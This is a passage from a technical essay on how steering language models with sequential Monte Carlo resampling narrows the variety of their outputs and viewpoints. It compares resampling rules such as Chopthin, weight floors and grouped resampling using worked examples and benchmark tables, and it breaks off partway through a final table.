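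Steering did not always reduce diversity. DATE, which adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt, raised the reward to 0.382 and left diversity slightly above its original level. Prompt accuracy also rose, so defects probably don't explain the diversity. In other cases, diversity can fall a lot for a small gain in reward. When Kim, Kim and colleagues doubled the strength of Best-of-N Guidance from 3 to 6, the average reward rose by only 0.016, while diversity fell by 0.031.

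Another of their tests suggests that the timing of steering matters. Guidance around step 40 of 100 improved the best image's prompt accuracy from 0.532 to 0.559. Guidance around step 80 raised the reward almost as much but left accuracy at 0.528, which they attribute to the layout having already settled. Copies made after that point can differ only in detail. Copies of an essay are similarly limited once its opening commits it to a position, although the image results cannot show when a text reaches that point.

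### Why best-of-2 can appear to preserve diversity

Verma and colleagues report more reassuring results from using best-of-2 and best-of-4 to repair the damage that watermarks do to a model's safety and truthfulness. Based on type-token ratios, they report that selection preserved or even increased diversity across the whole dataset. However, they say best-of-n by definition reduces variety among the candidates for a single prompt. The n candidates are still independent draws, but the user sees only one of them.

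A ratio computed over the whole dataset pools answers to different prompts. An answer about tax and an answer about soup use different words whatever position each takes, so the ratio cannot show whether people who ask the same question get different answers.

The voting example shows how much the ratio could miss. If a reward consistently ranks A above B and B above C, best-of-2 returns A 75% of the time, B 21% and C 4%. Two users then get different views 39% of the time instead of 62%, and the effective number of views falls from 2.8 to 2.0. If this happened on a thousand political questions, the answers would still cover a thousand topics, with nearly the same vocabulary as before. Using only two candidates limits the change, but if the reward ranks the views consistently, the change is not negligible.

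The same paper gives evidence that the substance of answers can change while the vocabulary stays varied. It sorts responses into safe answers, unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Best-of-4 reduced the share of unsafe answers in all four main models, as intended, and few pluralists would object to that. But a reward that favoured one side of a legitimate dispute could shift the shares of viewpoints in the same way, and the type-token ratio might not show it.

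The random draw added to the Gumbel watermark makes unlikely tokens more common, so it can increase the variety of wording by itself. Isolating the effect of selection requires comparing the modified watermark using one candidate with the same watermark using two.

The studies' findings are compatible because they measured different kinds of variety under different steering methods. Madhow and colleagues, like the image researchers, measured several outputs for one prompt, from samplers that copied particles and steered strongly. Verma and colleagues measured one output for each of many prompts, after a mild selection among independent candidates. A chatbot could easily show both results, with repetitive drafts for each user and a rich vocabulary across all its conversations. None of these studies measured how often two people who ask the same contested question get different views.

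### An experiment that would count viewpoints

Madhow and colleagues ran every setting five times, and Kim, Kim and colleagues used three random seeds, so both groups could answer part of the question from their existing outputs, without new labels. For each prompt, they could compare the average distance between two outputs from the same run with the average distance between two from different runs. If only outputs from the same run have become more alike, the cause is probably the loss of lineages. If outputs from different runs have also become more alike, the reward or its early estimates have favored similar outputs across runs.

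Counting viewpoints would require a new experiment. It could use 100 contested questions, and people from several sides would agree in advance on a list of positions for each. The researchers would test at least two models, one with a wide range of views before steering and one with a narrow range. They would compare four conditions to separate the causes of narrowing.

| Condition | What it measures |
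|---|---|
| Independent texts without a reward | the variety the model starts with |
| One text drawn by final reward from a very large independent pool | narrowing due to the reward's preference |
| SMC with random scores that have nothing to do with the text | chance loss of lineages |
| SMC with the real reward and estimates for unfinished text | the combined effect |

In the second condition, a pool of perhaps a thousand texts would approximate the tilted target. Using few particles usually weakens the reward's effect, so if the views returned by separate runs shift further in the last condition than in the second, the early estimates are a likely cause.

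With 100 runs per question and one returned text per run, each condition needs 10,000 labels. For each question, the standard error of each view's share would be at most five percentage points. To measure variety within a run, the researchers could label all sixteen texts from five runs per question, which adds 8,000 labels. A language model could do most of the labelling if human raters independently checked a random sample. The researchers should report the model's accuracy separately for each view, because a labeller that often mistakes C for B would create an apparent loss of C.

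The earlier calculations for the voting example give testable predictions. With random scores, texts from separate runs should still disagree 62% of the time. After twenty resamplings with equal weights, texts from the same run of sixteen should disagree 17% of the time if the opening settles the view, and closer to 45% if most texts take a side late. With a reward that favours A at β = 1, disagreement between texts from separate runs should fall to about 49%.

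Researchers could also label the same texts for tone, length and format, to detect any narrowing of style that a count of viewpoints would miss.

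## Resampling rules that keep more lineages

Steering can make a model's outputs less diverse through the reward, misjudged openings, or the chance loss of lineages. Chance loss is the easiest to reduce because it depends on how the sampler turns weights into copies. If the sampler draws each copy independently, a single resampling eliminates about a third of the particles even when all weights are equal. Other rules eliminate fewer, and most leave the tilted target unchanged.

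### Unbiased rules

A resampling rule is unbiased if the copies of each particle together carry, on average, the weight that the particle had before:

average of (number of copies × weight per copy) = old weight.

If every copy gets the weight 1/N, a particle with weight w must get N × w copies on average. Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2005) impose this condition on all the rules they compare in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*.

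The condition also applies to groups of texts. If the unfinished texts for view C hold 20% of the weight before resampling, they hold 20% on average afterwards, although in any single run they might hold nothing or 40%. All unbiased rules give the same average shares, but they differ in how far a single resampling strays from the original weights and in how many lineages it eliminates.

### Resampling less often

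The smallest change is to resample only when the effective sample size (ESS) falls below a threshold, usually N/2. No lineage can disappear between resamplings, and the sampler carries the weights forward, which doesn't affect the target distribution.

Gandy and Lau (2015), in *The chopthin algorithm for resampling*, measured how unnecessary resampling affects accuracy. They simulated a moving quantity and estimated its position from noisy measurements. With the noisiest measurements, which keep the weights fairly even, systematic resampling at every step gave a mean squared error 37% to 47% higher than systematic resampling only when the weights' unevenness passed a threshold. With precise measurements, the threshold made no difference because the weights became uneven at almost every step.

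A threshold helps little if the weights of a language model's texts diverge quickly. In *Keep the Lineages Alive*, Ahmadi and colleagues ran sixteen particles with a threshold of N/2 and checked the ESS at only eight points in each text. With independent draws, runs of the diffusion language model Dream-7B on grade-school math problems still ended with an average of 1.06 lineages.

### Drawing the copies more evenly

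Three common rules keep the copies at equal weight but make how many copies each particle gets less random. Residual resampling guarantees each particle the whole-number part of N × w copies and draws only the remaining copies at random. Stratified resampling lays the weights along a line of length 1, cuts the line into N equal segments and picks one random point in each. Systematic resampling also picks one point per segment, but uses the same random offset in all of them. All three are unbiased (*Central limit theorem for the stratified resampling mechanism*, 2023).

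In the story about the prince, all three rules always leave two lineages, whereas independent draws sometimes leave only one.

Systematic resampling mainly helps particles of middling weight. With sixteen particles, it always keeps one with exactly the average weight, but a particle with 0.3 times the average weight has a 30% chance of surviving, compared with 26% under independent draws. A view whose openings score badly therefore gains very little.

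Douc and colleagues prove that residual and stratified draws never add more random error than independent draws. They also give a counterexample showing that systematic resampling can, contrary to what many people assumed. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* calls systematic resampling the preferred choice in most tracking and robotics applications. To adapt the counterexample to views, suppose sixteen particles alternate along the line between texts for view B and texts for view A, and those for A hold 75% of the weight. Each text for A should get 1.5 copies on average and each text for B half a copy. Systematic resampling uses the same random offset for every draw, so either every text for B survives or none does, and B vanishes in half of all runs. Stratified draws would lose B in 0.4% of runs and independent draws in 1%.

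The example depends on the order of the particles, and shuffling them before each resampling largely removes the problem. Shuffling sixteen texts takes almost no computation. Douc and colleagues think such cases are rare, but a programmer who stores the particles in a regular order could create one by accident.

### Drawing without replacement

The sampler that Lew and colleagues introduced in 2023 avoids picking the same continuation twice. At each step it clones every unfinished particle K times, has the model extend each clone independently, and then cuts the set back to N. It always keeps the heaviest candidates, with their own weights. Each lighter candidate survives with a probability proportional to its weight, and the survivors among them all get the same higher weight. This compensates for the discarded candidates, so the rule is unbiased even though the final weights are unequal.

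Suppose four particles have two clones each, and the eight candidates have weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The first two survive unchanged. Two of the other six also survive, chosen at random with probabilities from 67% for the heaviest to 13% for the lightest, and each gets a weight of 0.15.

The candidate with weight 0.40 fills one place here, whereas under ordinary resampling it might have filled two or three. The rule prevents this immediate duplication, but lineages can still die out. Clones of the same particle share everything except their latest extension, and two clones can draw the same next token. With K = 3, one founder can have 3 descendants after one step, 9 after two and 27 after three, which is enough to fill a run of sixteen. Lew and colleagues did not count how many lineages survived. Their method also extends K times as many texts at each step,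 although with a cache the model does not have to process shared openings again.

### Chopthin

Gandy and Lau's rule, Chopthin, drops the requirement that all weights be equal after resampling. It only guarantees that the largest weight is at most η times the smallest, where the user chooses η. From the current weights it computes a threshold a and treats each particle according to its weight w:

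- If w is below a, the particle survives with probability w/a, and a survivor gets the weight a (thinning).
- If w is between a and ηa/2, the particle continues unchanged.
- If w is at least ηa/2, the particle gets 2w/(ηa) copies on average, which share its weight (chopping).

The threshold a is the value at which the expected numbers of copies add up to N. Gandy and Lau illustrate the search for it with η = 4 and the weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, which give a = 0.3375 and ηa/2 = 0.675.

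| Weight | Treatment | Expected copies | Survival under Chopthin | Systematic | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | thinned | 0.30 | 30% | 18% | 17% |
| 0.3 | thinned | 0.89 | 89% | 54% | 43% |
| 0.5 | unchanged | 1 | 100% | 89% | 63% |
| 0.9 | chopped | 1.33 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| 1.0 | chopped | 1.48 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Expected survivors | | | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The expected numbers of copies are fractions, so Chopthin uses systematic draws to turn them into whole numbers. In the most likely outcome, it drops the lightest particle and splits the heaviest in two. The new weights are 0.34, 0.50, 0.93, 0.52 and 0.52, which still add up to 2.8 because Chopthin spreads any weight lost or gained in thinning over the particles it chops. The rule is unbiased because the extra weight given to each particle that survives thinning offsets its chance of being dropped.

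Limiting the ratio also limits how low the ESS can fall. With η = 3 + √8 (about 5.83), the ESS after resampling is at least N/2. Chopthin returns every particle unchanged if the largest weight is less than about 2.9 times the smallest, so Gandy and Lau recommend running it at every step. In their tracking simulation, doing so reduced the mean squared error by up to 14% compared with systematic resampling at a threshold of N/2.

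Chopthin would help in the earlier example with sixteen particles, where the three openings for C score low early and independent draws lose all of them in 61% of runs. With η = 5.83, chopthin keeps each of these openings with a probability of 44%, and it always keeps at least one because it thins with systematic draws. If the finished texts for C then score higher than the rest, the sampler returns one of them about 33% of the time, compared with 34% when resampling only at the end and 22% with independent draws.

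### Chopthin on left-to-right models

In September 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues applied Chopthin to ordinary left-to-right language models in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*. They compared it with systematic resampling on three Qwen models and five benchmarks, using 32 particles. Their sampler used no external reward and targeted a distribution proportional to p0(y)², which makes already probable texts even more probable.

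Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one final text is correct. Chopthin raised coverage in thirteen of fifteen comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by 1.5 percentage points in the other. The largest gain was 5.6 points, for Qwen3-4B on the science questions of GPQA. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, coverage rose from 84.6% to 87.0%, and the 32 particles ended as 15.2 distinct texts instead of 13.0.

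To find out why, they tested a hybrid that chose the copies by Chopthin's rule but reset all weights to 1/N. This introduces bias, because thinned and chopped particles need unequal weights. The hybrid kept just as many distinct texts (15.2) but achieved only about half of the gain in coverage, so keeping different texts and preserving their unequal weights both contributed to the gain.

A user who reads only one answer benefits from higher coverage only if the system picks a correct text. Chopthin gave no consistent gain when the system drew the answer in proportion to the final weights, because the extra texts that Chopthin keeps tend to have low weights. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore merged identical texts and returned the answer supported by the largest number of distinct texts. With this rule, Chopthin was more accurate than systematic resampling in nine comparisons, equally accurate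 in two and less accurate in four.

The complete method matched or beat the original sampler in fourteen of fifteen comparisons. Its largest gain, from 29.8% to 40.4%, was again for Qwen3-4B on GPQA. But a single answer without resampling scored 39.9% there, so most of that gain only recovered accuracy the original sampler had lost.

### A floor under the weights

Chopthin limits how much the weights differ after resampling, but the weights it starts with can differ by any amount. If a particle's weight is a millionth of the largest, thinning almost certainly removes it. Gaps this large arise easily when each weight is a product over many tokens.

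Lineage-preserving SMC, which Ahmadi and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a floor on the weights to solve this problem. Before deciding whether to resample, the sampler raises every weight below 1/N of the largest weight to that level, where N is the number of particles. It then computes the ESS of the adjusted weights and applies Chopthin if the ESS is below N/2. If the floor were so high that the largest weight was always at most 5.83 times the smallest, the ESS could not fall below N/2 and the sampler would never resample. A floor of 1/N avoids this for six or more particles.

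Chopthin remains unbiased for the adjusted weights, but the floor introduces a bias by changing the original weights. At one boundary, it can shift up to (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of the total weight. With sixteen particles, this maximum is 48% and occurs if fifteen of them are at the floor. In the runs with the model LLaDA-1.5 on the GSM8K math problems, 24% of particles were at the floor but together held only 5.7% of the weight on average.

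This bias works against the reward, so it can help a view the reward disfavours. Suppose a run has eight texts for A, five for B and three for C, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 0.05. The floor raises C's share of the weight from less than a billionth to 2.2%. The ESS is then about 9, so the sampler does not resample and all three C texts survive. If their scores stay the same and the sampler carries the adjusted weights forward, C keeps this share to the end. However, the floor protects any text with a low weight, including a nonsensical one.

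The experiments used two diffusion language models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B, with sixteen particles and texts of up to 256 tokens. The models filled in text in blocks of 32 tokens and never revised a finished block, so copies shared their openings as they do in a left-to-right model. The main experiments based the weights on the model's confidence in its own tokens. On GSM8K, Ahmadi and colleagues tested three ways of drawing copies, each with and without the floor. The table shows the results for LLaDA-1.5.

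| Rule | Surviving lineages | Distinct texts | Particles lost per resampling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 90.8% |
| Independent draws with floor | 6.3 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 92.5% |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 90.8% |
| Systematic with floor | 7.6 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 93.6% |
| Chopthin | 7.5 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 92.9% |
| Chopthin with floor | 10.0 | 11.3 | 3.6 | 94.2% |

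Systematic resampling kept one more lineage than independent draws but did not raise coverage. This fits the earlier calculation, in which drawing more evenly barely helped the particles with the lowest weights. The floor raised coverage under every rule, including Chopthin.

The same comparison on all four benchmarks shows that the starting conditions matter. HumanEval and MBPP test short programs.

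| Model and benchmark | Lineages: independent draws | Lineages: Chopthin | Lineages: Chopthin with floor | Coverage: independent draws | Coverage: Chopthin with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH-500 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 54.2% | 63.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5, HumanEval | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 50.0% | 59.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5, MBPP | 10.4 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 55.6% | 58.7% |
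| Dream-7B, MATH-500 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 44.2% | 58.8% |
| Dream-7B, GSM8K | 1.06 | 1.10 | 4.4 | 78.5% | 89.9% |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 49.4% | 75.0% |
| Dream-7B, MBPP | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 62.2% | 70.8% |

With independent draws, nearly every run on Dream-7B collapsed to one or two lineages, and Chopthin alone hardly helped. On GSM8K, its sixteen particles contained only 1.3 distinct texts, compared with 5.4 with the floor added. The weights must already have been too far apart for a limit on the returned weights to help.

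For each problem, Ahmadi and colleagues also calculated how likely independent draws would have been to remove a surviving correct lineage, using the lineage and resampling step at which removal was most likely. On GSM8K with the full method, this probability exceeded one half for 87% of the problems that LLaDA-1.5 solved in at least one text, and for 96% of those that Dream-7B solved. Independent draws would not necessarily have failed on all these problems, because other correct lineages might have survived in the same runs.

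Coverage also rose, by 1.8 to 5.0 points, when the weights came from a process reward model for mathematics, but the gains were smaller than with weights from the model's own confidence. This setup is closer to the reward-weighted resampling used for steering, except that the sampler discarded the adjusted weights at every block and computed new ones from the current score.

The method itself needed no extra model evaluations, and the average time per problem stayed at about two minutes. All runs used sixteen particles and short texts, so the method's effect on long essays is unknown.

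### How the choice of the final answer matters

A higher chance that at least one text is correct did not always mean a more accurate final answer. Lineage-preserving SMC had higher accuracy in eleven of twelve comparisons when a reward model chose the final answer. The largest gains were 7.9 points on LLaDA-1.5 and 18.3 points on Dream-7B, both on HumanEval. Accuracy fell only for Dream-7B on MATH-500 with reward-model weights, from 49.2% to 48.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in six of the twelve comparisons.

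Ahmadi and colleagues saved all sixteen texts from each run, so they could apply different selection rules to the same sets. These results are for Dream-7B on GSM8K, with confidence weights.

| How the system picks the answer | Accuracy with independent draws | Accuracy with Chopthin and floor |
|---|---|---|
| Highest model confidence | 77.6% | 70.6% |
| Majority of all texts | 77.7% | 72.9% |
| Majority of distinct texts | 78.1% | 81.3% |
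| Highest reward-model score | 78.2% | 86.7% |

The selection rule hardly matters with independent draws because the sixteen texts are nearly all the same, but it changes accuracy by sixteen points when more lineages are kept. The first two rules do worse than they did with independent draws because the run now includes more texts to which the model assigns low probability, and many of those texts are wrong.

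How a system chooses its output matters for viewpoints too, even if no position is correct. If a run keeps ten drafts for position A, four for B and two for C, a majority vote always returns A. Drawing a draft in proportion to its weight can return any of the three positions, and showing all sixteen drafts lets the reader see them together. A chatbot that always returns the most confident or most popular text would hide the extra variety that the sampler preserved.

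### Rewriting duplicates

Another approach accepts that resampling makes duplicates and changes them afterwards. The standard tool is Metropolis–Hastings rejuvenation. For a text x, the sampler proposes an altered text x′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, [γ(x′) × Q(x | x′)] / [γ(x) × Q(x′ | x)]),

where γ is the target for unfinished text, up to a constant, and Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If the base model writes the new part and γ is p0 times the prefix score V, the base probabilities cancel and the formula becomes min(1, V(x′)/V(x)). A rewrite that doubles V always replaces the old text. One that halves V does so half the time, and otherwise the old text stays. These probabilities balance the moves in both directions, so if the particles follow the target before the step, they still do so afterwards.

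In April 2026, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used a selective version. After resampling, their sampler takes each duplicate whose reward is below a threshold and twice proposes a new version of its latest block. To judge a proposal, the model writes two short continuations of the old text and two of the new text, and the sampler compares how promising they look.

This version lacks the textbook guarantee because the rewriting step uses a different target from the resampling step, one that raises the base probabilities to the fourth power. The rewriting step also leaves high-reward texts alone, so the sampler can propose moves from a low to a high reward but never back. Duplicates of the best texts therefore remain identical until the next extension.

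| Model | Benchmark | SMC | With look-ahead and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | HumanEval | 62.8% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 38.8% | 42.4% |

In a separate test on 82 HumanEval problems, ordinary SMC reached 73% accuracy with sixteen particles and did not improve with more, while the full method reached 94% with more computation. The full method adds both look-ahead and rewriting, so the comparisons do not show how much each contributes. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues reported accuracy but did not count distinct texts or lineages.

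Rewriting only the latest block can't restore an opening lost in earlier resampling. With the 512-token blocks used for mathematics, the first block might contain most of a short essay, so rewriting it right after the first resampling could produce a different position. With the 64-token blocks used for code, an essay's position might have been set several blocks earlier, in which case rewriting would give the copies different examples and phrasing in support of the same view.

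### Refining whole texts

Particle Gibbs sampling repeats the entire run and carries one finished text from each run into the next. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies it to diffusion language models. The unsteered model first writes one complete text, called the reference. The sampler then runs SMC with one particle reserved for the reference. This particle replays the reference's history step by step, and resampling can't remove it. The other particles start afresh, but resampling can replace them with copies of the reference's unfinished text. At the end of the run, the sampler draws one finished text with probability proportional to its weight, and this text becomes the reference for the next run.

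If the weights are accurate, the reference's distribution approaches the tilted target over many rounds, even with few particles per round. Ordinary SMC approaches the target only as the number of particles grows. In practice, Dang and colleagues estimate the weights of unfinished texts by sampling completions.

On GSM8K, the method was 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than SMC with the same computation. An adaptive version that stops as soon as a text's reward exceeds a threshold was 1.1 to 2.8 points more accurate, reaching 90.07% with computation equivalent to 2.9 particles on average and 94.47% with 24.8. Adding rounds continued to improve accuracy after adding particles no longer did.

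Sampling closer to the target can reduce variety across runs. In the voting example, suppose the rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, with β = 0.25 and two particles per round that the sampler weights only at the end. The reference is an argument for A 71% of the time after one round, 86% after three and 90% after five, approaching the target's 92%. People who each ask once therefore get arguments for the same option more often as the number of rounds increases.

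The method can also get stuck on one opening. If all the particles in a round end up descending from one ancestor, that ancestor must be the reference, because the reference always survives resampling. The next reference then starts the same way as the last. With few particles and many resamplings, several rounds might pass before the opening changes, and an essay generated from left to right would keep arguing the same position until then.

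### More lineages and more views

The benefit of extra lineages depends on how often the base model produces each view. Suppose that 20% of the base model's texts argue for C, that a text's opening determines its view, and that a lineage's survival doesn't depend on its view. The chance that a run includes a text arguing for C is then 20% with one surviving lineage, 67% with five and 89% with ten. If only 2% of the base model's texts argue for C, the chance with ten lineages is 18%.

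A strong reward also limits the gain. With the rewards above and β = 0.25, C has a 1% share of the tilted target, and no unbiased rule changes that. An unbiased rule can keep a text for C in the run at a low weight, where someone who reads all the drafts will find it, but someone who receives a single text drawn by weight will rarely see it. The floor raises low weights somewhat, but it does so based on their size, regardless of what the text argues.

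None of these studies sorted texts by viewpoint or style, and nearly all of their evidence comes from problems with correct answers. Counting lineages is not a substitute for sorting texts this way, because ten essays that each open with a different anecdote count as ten lineages even if they all conclude that voting should be compulsory.

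## Methods that protect different kinds of answer

A resampling rule that uses only weights treats the last remaining essay for view C like any other low-weight particle. To protect a view, a sampler has to group the particles that belong together. It can group them by content, by ancestry, or by a kind of answer assigned before the model writes anything. Several of these methods come from object tracking, and none of the studies below sorted texts by the position they take on a contested question.

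### Resampling inside clusters

A particle filter that follows several football players through a video tends to end up with all its particles on one player. *Maintaining Multi-Modality Through Mixture Tracking* (Vermaak, Doucet and Pérez, 2003) replaces the single filter with a mixture of filters that affect each other only through their weights in the mixture, so a heavily weighted filter can't take particles from a lightly weighted one. *Generic Vehicle Tracking Framework Capable of Handling Occlusions* (2018) uses the same structure and resamples separately within each filter. *Generic Tracking and Probabilistic Prediction Framework and Its Application in Autonomous Driving* (2019) adds a step to reassign particles that drift from one filter to another. Each particle carries its share of the weight with it, so the regrouping leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

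Fan and Heller (2018), in *k-means*, apply the idea to any particle filter. When the ESS falls below N/2, their sampler does the following:

1. It sorts the particles into clusters by similarity.
2. It adds up the weight v in each cluster.
3. From each cluster it draws as many new particles as the cluster had before, in proportion to the weights inside the cluster.
4. It gives every new particle in a cluster of n particles the weight v/n.

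The last step adjusts the particles' weights to correct for the protected places. A cluster with many particles and little total weight keeps its particles, but each one gets a small weight. Fan and Heller prove that the weighted particles represent the same distribution on average as before, so the method keeps the tilted target.

The paper tests the clustered filter on tracking and simulated data, not on language. In one test, each filter had to reconstruct an aircraft's path from its speed and height above the ground, without being given its starting point. The ordinary filter dropped one of the possible paths earlier than the clustered filter did. The paper shows this on a map but gives no error rates.

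In the voting example, suppose there are sixteen particles, eight for view A, five for B and three for C, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively and β = 0.25. The table compares one ordinary resampling with two kinds of resampling within each view. The last row omits Fan and Heller's correction and resets all weights to 1/16.

| Resampling | Expected texts for A, B and C | Run still has a text for C | One text drawn by weight argues for C |
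|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, independent draws | 14.7, 1.2 and 0.1 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Within views, corrected weights | 8, 5 and 3 | 100% | 0.6% |
| Within views, equal weights | 8, 5 and 3 | 100% | 19% |

The corrected version increases variety for someone who reads all sixteen drafts from a run, but not across runs. Dropping the correction increases variety in both cases, but it changes the target distribution.

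### The target of resampling within views

That different target has a simple form, derived below. The derivation is not a published result about language models, although Fan and Heller state the uncorrected rule for a single resampling as an intermediate step.

Write g for the view that a text y takes. The base probability of y is the base share of its view times its probability among texts for that view, p0(g) × p0(y | g). Resampling inside the view multiplies the second factor by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by Z_g, the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's texts for that view. The number of places for the view stays the same, so the first factor doesn't change. The result is

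q(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_g.

The ordinary tilted target has the same formula, but with one constant Z for all texts, whereas here each view g has its own constant Z_g. Using separate constants is equivalent to replacing the reward r(y) with r(y) − β log Z_g, which removes any advantage the reward gives a view as a whole. The reward still affects the relative probability of two essays for C, but no longer affects how likely C is relative to A.

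Among all distributions that keep the base model's view shares, the new target also maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from p0. This is because the divergence splits into a part between views, which is zero when the shares are fixed, and a part within each view, where the tilted distribution maximizes the same objective.

The amount of reward lost by resampling within views depends on how much the views overlap in quality. In the earlier example, 80% of the texts for A, 60% of those for B and 40% of those for C are accepted. At β = 0.25, the ordinary target consists of 99.1% accepted texts and has view shares of 60%, 27% and 12%. The grouped target keeps the shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, and 98.9% of its texts are accepted, so keeping the minority view barely lowers the accepted share. Among texts for C, the accepted share rises from 40% to 97%. But if every text for A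 scores 1, every text for B 0.5 and every text for C 0, resampling within views cannot change the average reward, which stays at 0.65, whereas the ordinary tilt raises it to 0.96.

Grouping also prevents one harm caused by misjudging openings. Earlier, a scorer that underrated every opening for C eliminated that view in 61% of runs. Within the group for C, the scorer underrates all openings equally, so the error cancels.

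### Where grouped resampling breaks down

The protection starts only when the labeller can assign an unfinished text to a view. Neutral openings are safe before then because their copies can still develop in different directions. But a view can be lost if the score responds to a text's direction before the labeller does. With the ideal score, openings that lead to C get less weight as soon as they are distinguishable from the others. Resampling among the "undecided" texts can then remove them while the group for C is still empty.

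Even a few labelling mistakes can do a lot of damage. Suppose the labeller puts one text for B into the group with the three texts for C. At β = 0.25 that text has 71% of the group's weight, so it gets nearly three of the four places on average, and in 26% of runs it gets all four. Clustering accuracy matters in the uncorrected version because the groups define the target. Fan and Heller say that it doesn't matter for their purpose, and this is right for the corrected version, where a poor grouping only protects the wrong particles.

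Someone also has to define the groups. Splitting A into essays about civic duty and essays about turnout leaves A's total share at 50%, because each part keeps its own base share. Merging groups is riskier, because resampling can change the shares within a group. If B and C form a single group called "other positions", B gains share at C's expense, and C falls from 20% of the output to about 4%.

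The shares come from the base model, which may have learned them from its training data. A view with weak arguments keeps its places, and so does a group of incoherent text. Grouping also cannot add a view that the initial draw missed, and the draw misses C in 3% of runs with sixteen particles. Using several rewards would address a different problem, the preference in the score.

Small groups can still lose their internal diversity quickly. Under Ahmadi and colleagues' formula for surviving lineages, one resampling with equal weights and independent draws leaves on average 5.3 of the eight lineages for A, 3.4 of the five for B and 2.1 of the three for C. The total, 10.7, is hardly more than the 10.3 that survive without groups. After ten such resamplings, two drafts for C descend from different founders less than 2% of the time, compared with 26% for two drafts for A. The reader would therefore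 get three versions of one essay for C. Using a gentler rule such as Chopthin inside each group would slow this loss.

A small group also leaves few texts to select from. With the reward that accepts 40% of the texts for C, all three of C's texts are unacceptable in 22% of runs. Resampling once within the group therefore raises the accepted share for C to only about 77% on average, compared with 97% in the target, while A, with eight particles, almost reaches its target. The minority view keeps its share but is represented by weaker essays.

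### Grouping by ancestry

Deciding which particles are similar is often the hardest part. Vallivaara, Duan and colleagues (2025) avoid it in *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* by grouping particles by ancestry. Their filter records which particle descends from which and counts each ancestor's living descendants. An ancestor becomes the root of a cluster if it has at least k living descendants and none of its children has that many. They set k to 5% of all particles.

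Before resampling, the filter rescales the weights so that each cluster's total weight equals its share of the particles. Selection then works mostly inside clusters, as in the grouped voting example. Two additions change the shares. The filter doubles the weights of particles that belong to no cluster, which protects small branches. At each step, a random 5% of the particles also leave their clusters and compete in a common pool. This "inheritance tax" is meant to take particles away from clusters that have reached a dead end. If texts for C lost every one of these contests, C's share would fall from 20% to about 7% over twenty resamplings. The method therefore preserves neither the tilted target nor the exact base shares.

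Vallivaara and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot estimating its position in a square environment, where its sensor could not distinguish between four places. A run succeeded if the filter kept all four possible positions for 500 steps.

| Particles | Ordinary filter | Ancestry clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 96% |
| 2,500 | 30% | 100% |

The gain is large, but the method needed about a thousand particles even for four possibilities. Language model samplers often use sixteen, and 5% of sixteen is less than one particle. Every particle would therefore form its own cluster and, apart from the tax, selection would stop. Using the method on text would require a larger k.

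A second test used 5,000 particles to track a walk through a real university building, recorded on a phone. The ancestry method found the right path in all twenty runs and the ordinary filter in eleven. Two methods that protect particles in areas of the floor plan with few particles did worse than the ordinary filter, succeeding in seven and eight runs. One probable reason is that particles walking in opposite directions along a corridor occupy the same spot, so grouping them by position puts them together.

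Similarly, with text, clustering by general-purpose embeddings may group essays for and against compulsory voting together. Grouping by ancestry would separate them if they had different openings, but it would also separate two essays that argue the same side and began independently. The paper notes the same limit in its own setting, where particles at one location can have entirely separate histories.

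### Choosing a set whose members differ

A different approach scores whole sets of candidates. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours good items which are unlike each other. For two candidates with qualities q1 and q2 and similarity s, a set's score in the standard version is the determinant

q1² × q2² × (1 − s²).

Suppose two drafts for A have qualities 1.0 and 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9, and a draft for C has quality 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 to the better draft for A. The two drafts for A score 0.15 as a pair, while the better draft for A and the draft for C score 0.33, so the method picks the second pair even though the draft for C has lower quality. If the embedding instead gives the draft for C a similarity of 0.85 because it concerns the same topic, that pair scores 0.10 and the method picks the two drafts for A.

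*D5P4* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to diffusion language models. At each step, every retained text produces several continuations. The method measures quality by the model's entropy and similarity by its internal representations, then looks for the set of continuations with the highest determinant. The set must contain exactly one continuation of each retained text, so no lineage can die out, however low its quality.

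The choice is deterministic and uses no external reward, so the method doesn't draw from the tilted target. It was nevertheless tested on language, with the model LLaDA producing four solutions to each GSM8K problem. The table shows two ways of filling in the text, either starting with the most confident positions or in a partly random order.

| Selection | One solution correct, confident order | At least one of four, confident order | One solution correct, random order | At least one of four, random order |
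|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent texts | 44.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% | 69.4% |
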